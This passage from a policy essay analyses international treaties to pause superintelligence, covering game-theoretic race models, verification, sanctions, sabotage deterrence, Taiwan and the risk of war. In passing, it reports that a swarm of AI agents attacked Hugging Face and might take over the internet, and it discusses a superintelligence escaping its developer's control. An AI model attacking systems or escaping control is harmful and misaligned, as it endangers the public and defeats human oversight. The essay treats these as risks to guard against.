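A licensing system could leave a few approved companies, and the officials who approve them, in control of the most capable AI. Expensive assessments would favour companies that are already large. Inspectors would also need to monitor data centres and researchers, and a government could misuse this monitoring against its critics.

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some of these risks but think the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology. They would limit the inspectors' power through narrow legal authority, transparency and joint control by several countries. Their reply works better for a flat cap than for licences. A cap stops everyone from training the largest models, so no company gains a monopoly on them, whereas licences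 let some companies continue while their competitors cannot, and the public has to trust whoever chooses which ones.

### Less careful developers

If careful companies slow down, others can overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

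Gan thinks catching up would take somewhat longer, because developers who are behind learn a great deal from the leader and have less and less to copy once the leader stops. In his model, a country six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. But he finds that rules that make the leading country's own development safer can increase the danger to the world if they slow the leader while its rival keeps racing.

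If one country limits chips, developers could move their work abroad. The usual answer is to apply the limits to every country that could train a dangerous model. That would remove the advantage of moving, though some researchers might still go to countries that refuse inspections. This is a good argument for a wide agreement, but it gives a country little reason to impose limits alone.

### Benefits that arrive later

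Every year of delay also postpones any benefits of more capable AI, including medical treatments that some patients will not live to receive. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty gives up beneficial abilities. They would reduce the loss by keeping existing models in use and allowing specialised ones, but this would not replace discoveries that only larger models could make.

They consider the delay worthwhile because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. However, the case for a delay depends on how much of that risk it would remove. Suppose each year of delay loses 1 percent of AI's potential value, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it. Under these assumptions, a five-year delay would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than five percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent would need to believe that the delay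 would cut it by more than half, while someone who puts it at 3 percent could not justify the delay even if it removed the danger completely.

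## Why rivals would sign, and what follows if one cheats or leaves

A government that thinks a delay is worthwhile may still refuse one for fear that its rival would carry on. Whether an agreement could overcome this fear depends on what each government would do if it knew the other had stopped.

### Two versions of the race

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) uses invented scores to describe two countries that could each develop superintelligence. The table here matches the paper's explanation rather than its printed table, which swaps the 2s and the 0s. Country A's score comes first in each cell.

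| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A does better by stopping too (10 instead of 2). If B races, A does better by racing (1 instead of 0). This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt: each country would stop if it were sure of the other. It doesn't need to be completely sure. If *p* is the chance that B stops, A should stop when

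10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p), which means p > 1/9, or about 11 percent

Suppose instead that a country that races alone scores 12, because it expects to dominate the other.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B now face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 1, although both could have scored 10.

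Verification helps in both cases, but in different ways. In the trust dilemma it gives each country the confidence it needs to stop, and Katzke and Futerman point out that it can do this without being perfect. In the prisoner's dilemma, knowing that the other side has stopped only makes racing more tempting. Inspections help there only if a cheater expects to be caught in time for its rival to resume racing. If *q* is the chance of that, a cheater scores 1 when caught and 12 otherwise, so cheating is worse than complying when

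12 × (1 − q) + 1 × q < 10, which means q > 2/11, or about 18 percent

The result depends heavily on how quickly the rival can respond. If the cheater kept enough of a head start to score 8 even when caught, the chance of detection would have to exceed 50 percent to deter it. If it still scored 10 or more when caught, even certain detection would not deter it.

### Which version is closer to the truth

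*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country measures its security by its relative position:

security = own AI capability − rivalry × rival's AI capability

In the formula, a country that slows down for safety loses security if its rival doesn't slow down too. That result is largely built into the formula, which has no term for a disaster that hits both countries.

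Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence rests on an assumption that also gives reasons to fear the race. It assumes that a superintelligence could overpower a nuclear-armed state. A system that strong would threaten its own developer if it escaped control, and rivals would have reason to attack before it was finished. The few people in charge of it could also overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

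In one example, the United States expects a 10 percent chance of disaster if it builds a superintelligence. If it holds back, it expects a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as the disaster, so it builds its own. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 percent would reverse the decision, even if the United States cared only about its own survival.

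But inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also reveal military weaknesses. Research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, which Katzke and Futerman cite, found that this is the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman think the problem is manageable because a superintelligence project would need very large data centres and a state could keep its military computing elsewhere. That is plausible for the higher limits in the draft treaties, but under MIRI's limit, inspectors would have to look inside much smaller clusters, including military ones.

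### Why a large lead makes a deal harder

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when two self-interested countries would stop. A country that wins the race without stopping has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Their key variable, *C*, is how bad losing control would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. If the leader has stopped, the country that is behind will also stop when

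C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15 ÷ σ)) × leader's chance of winning − 1

*W* is the share of the prize that the loser does not get, and *σ* measures uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build a superintelligence. The next table applies their formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and there is little uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1). It lists the leader's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

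| Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Both race or both stop, depending on trust | Only the country behind races | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no leader) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | C above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | C above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |

A bigger lead makes the leader more willing to stop alone, but it makes the country behind less willing to join a pause, because a pause preserves the lead and the country behind would probably still lose afterwards. When the two are level, each would join at a *C* of 1.6, but when the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning, the country behind would join only at 3.6. Sharing the benefits makes it easier for both to stop. If the loser kept 30 percent of the prize, two evenly matched countries could agree to stop at a *C* of 0.8.

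The model comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it makes some large simplifications. There are only two countries, each chooses once, and both consider a catastrophe equally bad. The race also ends when one country wins, although in reality the loser might carry on and cause its own catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more afraid of losing control of AI, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence includes the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023 and polls of Americans, 64 percent of whom think superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, but it has since been revoked. Public opinion in the United States is also weak evidence of what the Chinese government fears.

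### What China has said

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence. It warns that China may feel compelled to try if Americans keep talking about a race. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank opposed to a ban, points out that in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement shows what one Chinese company wants, but not whether the Chinese government would let it pursue that plan under an agreement.

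The Chinese government's main objection is to arrangements that exclude it. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that every country has an equal right to develop AI and that AI should remain under human control. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and it opposes using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The organisation was founded in July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*.

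Under an American proposal, the United States and China would both have slowed AI development while China's access to chips stayed restricted. According to the same article, China's Foreign Ministry called the proposal fearmongering in September 2026, and the state-run Global Times called it a Cold War playbook.

The Brussels Times argues that China also has economic reasons to refuse. Its models are catching up, and it is adding power stations much faster than the United States, where local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026. Chinese models have also become popular because they are cheap. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, the American share of usage fell from about 70 percent to 30 percent in a year. A limit now would therefore stop China just as its advantages become clearer.

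These objections apply less to a limit that is the same for both countries. Under the MIRI draft, neither country could train a new model above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the United States would lose most of the benefit of its extra chips. But the draft also gives the United States a veto on chipmaking equipment, which China would probably want removed before it signed.

### Slowing down with or without China

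The proposal that China rejected came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had started to speed up AI research, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

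Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he also wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" by denying China advanced chips and preventing it from copying American models.

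In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He proposed laws that include speed limits on AI self-improvement, and repeated that the United States should seek an agreement with China without relaxing its export controls. But China would then be agreeing to stay behind, which Roussel and colleagues' model suggests is when it has the least reason to agree.

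Goldstein and Salib (2026) make this objection in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should seek one that slows both countries and be ready to threaten "throttling" to get it. The supply of chips is the obvious thing to throttle. Their approach is tougher than in early 2025, when they argued that the rational response to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was collaboration instead of a race.

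ChinaTalk argued in December that the United States could slow down without any deal, because Chinese companies rely so much on American progress. They train on American models' answers, buy training materials more cheaply once these are no longer new, and learn which methods work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap. If American companies held back new models for another six months, Chinese companies would have nothing newer to copy during that time, so the gap might hardly change.

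Restricting American companies' compute would shorten the lead more, but by less than it seems. The Institute for Progress calculates that the leading American companies' 16-fold advantage in compute is worth about 13 months. If each halving shortens the lead by the same amount, giving up half their compute would shorten it by a little over three months.

ChinaTalk's argument is fairly convincing for a modest slowdown, but it wouldn't work for a full stop, because China could keep going after it caught up. The argument also assumes that China stays short of chips. If American companies learn to prevent copying, delaying their models will no longer slow China much, although China would be further behind to begin with. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects copiers to find ways around them.

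The full halt that Scher and colleagues want requires China's consent. An analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that China would make strong safety commitments or keep them. Babic and Wong (2026) oppose trying to win the AI race regardless of the consequences, and think the United States and China should seek common ground with rivals as well as friends. They also expect other countries to gain bargaining power from strengths such as Saudi Arabia's energy and India's engineers.

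### How much pressure the United States can apply

A threat to restrict trade is risky because China can do the same. In October 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, China extended its export controls to rare-earth magnets and the knowledge needed to process rare earths. It already restricted gallium, germanium, graphite and tungsten, some of which chipmakers use. Later that year Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in which China guaranteed supplies of rare earths and the United States reduced its tariffs.

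Since then, the American government has held back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting the truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). A Brookings researcher quoted by NDTV says that American data centres depend on many Chinese components, so a trade war could also slow American AI. China might therefore doubt that the United States would carry out Goldstein and Salib's threat.

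China would also have to believe that signing would end the pressure. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicted that Congress would add export controls after the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, and that Democrats and Republicans who distrust China would push for a firmer line. China would gain little by signing if the controls were going to tighten anyway. A treaty would need to state which controls the United States would lift and when, and Congress would have to support it.

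### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The U.S. and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May. China announced a new government dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, but the United States did not immediately issue a matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Center for American Progress later urged both governments to use their September meeting to discuss slowing AI down.

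Xi's visit to Washington that month produced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a two-month extension of the trade truce and a promise to meet again in China. The two governments even used different names for their AI dialogue. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) gives the American name as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

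None of these results limited chips or training. Xi spoke of shared responsibility and human control but did not agree to slow down. Trump, who would have to sign a mutual limit for the United States, didn't want one either. He wrote that he wanted AI "exactly where it is".

They were due to meet again in Shenzhen in November. Just before Trump left for Asia, his administration published the rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to chips. GZERO Media thought the administration had designed the rule to satisfy critics at home without antagonising China too much. The Shenzhen talks did not lead the United States to suspend the rule, which took effect as planned.

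### A joint proposal for verification

Researchers from both sides have meanwhile worked on what such talks could cover. The verification paper that Shih and colleagues published on 24 November has 12 authors, including the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong. It draws lessons from past cooperation and considers how to turn broad aims into specific claims that another country could check. For example, a country could replace "we develop AI responsibly", which is too vague to check, with "we trained no model above 10²⁶ FLOP this year".

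The paper divides the methods of checking into oversight, proof and infrastructure. Visits by inspectors are a form of oversight, re-running a sample of a developer's training is closer to proof, and sensors in data centres or security features in chips are infrastructure. The paper presents these methods as complementary, which makes sense because each has different weaknesses. Inspectors can ask staff what a computation is for but see only part of the work, while sensors monitor constantly but can't be used to question anyone.

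The paper is not a draft treaty, and neither government has adopted it. It leaves open which arrangements both countries would accept. The obvious next step would be for the two countries to test a method together on a small cluster that contains nothing secret. They could do this without slowing down, and it would give them some experience before they had to trust the results.

### Responses to a violation

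Most proposals would first cut off access to chips and equipment, then impose wider sanctions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also let members take "protective actions" if sanctions fail or would take too long, including cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Members could also take these actions against countries that never joined, but the actions would have to be proportionate and could not be used to take territory or overthrow a government.

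*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence without a treaty. If a country's AI project comes close to letting it dominate the others, they expect rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. Rivals would begin by spying on the project and secretly disrupting its training runs. If that failed, they could attack its power supply and eventually bomb the data centre.

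Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project has the advantage of not requiring China's consent. But each country must know how far the other has got, and they must agree at least roughly on what would provoke an attack. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas an AI project has to be stopped before it succeeds, and its progress may come from a better method that satellite images would not show. Sabotage may also only delay a project if its developers have copies of the model elsewhere.

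### A state that leaves with its chips

Losing access is a weak penalty for a country that already has enough chips. The Institute for Progress puts China's stock at 4.6 million H100-equivalents. A tenth of these, running at 40 percent of peak speed, could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about six days and a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about two months. Even prompt sanctions would probably have little effect in that time.

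To prevent this, the MIRI draft would require a country to give a year's notice before leaving. During that year, the country would have to hand over or disable its AI chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under inspection. This safeguard depends on the departing country's compliance, and a government that was leaving in order to train a powerful model would have strong reason to refuse. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also has a notice period, and it didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

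An agreement would work better if it made a quick return to large training runs difficult from the start. Members could spread their chips over many sites with slow connections between them, or keep some in other countries. A government that broke the agreement would then need time to gather or reconnect its chips, and inspectors would see it doing so. These measures would also slow legitimate work, and a country might not want chips it depends on to be under someone else's control.

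If the United States or China cheated or left, the most credible penalty would probably be that the other would start racing to develop AI too. That response needs no council vote, and both countries would still have the chips for it. But the threat would not deter a country that could resume much faster than the other, so negotiators would have to compare how quickly each side could restart as well as how many chips each has.

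Over the longer term, leaving the agreement is easier for a country that has its own fabs. A country that only imports chips cannot replace them as they fail once it leaves. China could keep making its own, though in small numbers, and the United States could probably rely on its allies to keep supplying it.

### A non-member with its own fabs

If the United States and China both joined, a country such as South Korea would find it hard to stay out. Its memory-chip makers need foreign machines, and it relies on American protection. If members refused it equipment and spare parts, it would probably join or agree to inspections before its production suffered badly.

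The same threat would achieve much less if China stayed out, because China already does without EUV machines and increasingly makes its own equipment. Members could slow its production by stopping repairs and supplies, but they would have no inspectors in its factories and would have to rely on intelligence. An agreement without China would therefore be much like today's export controls, with the added drawback that its members had limited themselves.

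Force against a non-member would also be hard to justify legally. A treaty does not normally bind countries that haven't signed it, and the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council, where China has a veto. Members could argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten them as much as an armed attack, but they would have to convince other governments before there was proof of the danger.

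### Taiwan

Taiwan is the hardest case, because China claims the island and both China and the United States want its chips. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on their fabs helps protect them from invasion, an idea known as the "silicon shield". A limit on production would fall mainly on TSMC and might weaken that protection. Taiwan could want security guarantees before agreeing, and China would strongly object to them.

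There is little research on how Taiwan would behave. *GPS-Bench* (2026) simulated the dispute over chip controls with AI models playing 13 governments, companies and other groups. In the simulation, Taiwan favored keeping the controls because they made its fabs indispensable. The players formed 77 coalitions, but none included both the American and Chinese sides. This is weak evidence, since the models may only have repeated what people have already written about the dispute.

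Enforcement could be dangerous even if Taiwan complied. China might accuse TSMC of secretly making chips and use the accusation to justify a blockade. The MIRI draft forbids members to use protective actions to gain territory, but that rule would be hard to enforce against China. A better safeguard would be to keep both American and Chinese inspectors at TSMC's plants, so that China could not easily claim ignorance of what they were making. Taiwan might object to Chinese inspectors, in which case it could insist on inspectors from neutral countries instead.

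The United States could pressure Taiwan without using force, because TSMC relies on American equipment and Taiwan relies on American arms. But if Taiwan's factories stopped working, most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips would stop too. That might suit a government that wanted a complete halt, but it would also deprive everyone of the chips the agreement allowed.

### Whether enforcement could start a war

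In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote that governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Critics object that an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could lead to nuclear war, which is much better understood than superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman note that a cyberattack or a conventional strike may be more tempting than a nuclear one, because the attacker might expect a limited response. If the attacker was wrong, the conflict could grow.

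One reply is that the danger of an attack would exist even without a treaty, because a government might strike if it believed that a rival was about to build a system that could defeat its nuclear forces. An agreement could make an attack less likely by giving the rival a way to prove that the suspicion was false. This is a good argument for inspections, but it does not show that a treaty should authorise strikes. Written permission could make governments more willing to use force, and they might act on poor intelligence.

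Supporters also say that force would be a last resort. Smaller penalties would come first, giving the accused country several chances to stop, and a credible threat of force might make using it unnecessary. But if a forbidden training run takes a week, a government may not have time to try sanctions first, and it would have to decide whether to attack before inspectors could confirm what was happening. Making a quick breakout harder would therefore reduce the risk of war as well as the risk of cheating.

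The MIRI draft also asks members not to retaliate against protective actions that follow its rules. A small country might have no choice but to comply, but the United States and China would be very unlikely to accept a strike on their territory. Between those two, enforcement would have to rely mostly on inspections, economic pressure and the threat to resume the AI race. If one of them lost control of a training run, it could use their new incident hotline to warn the other before the accident was mistaken for a violation.
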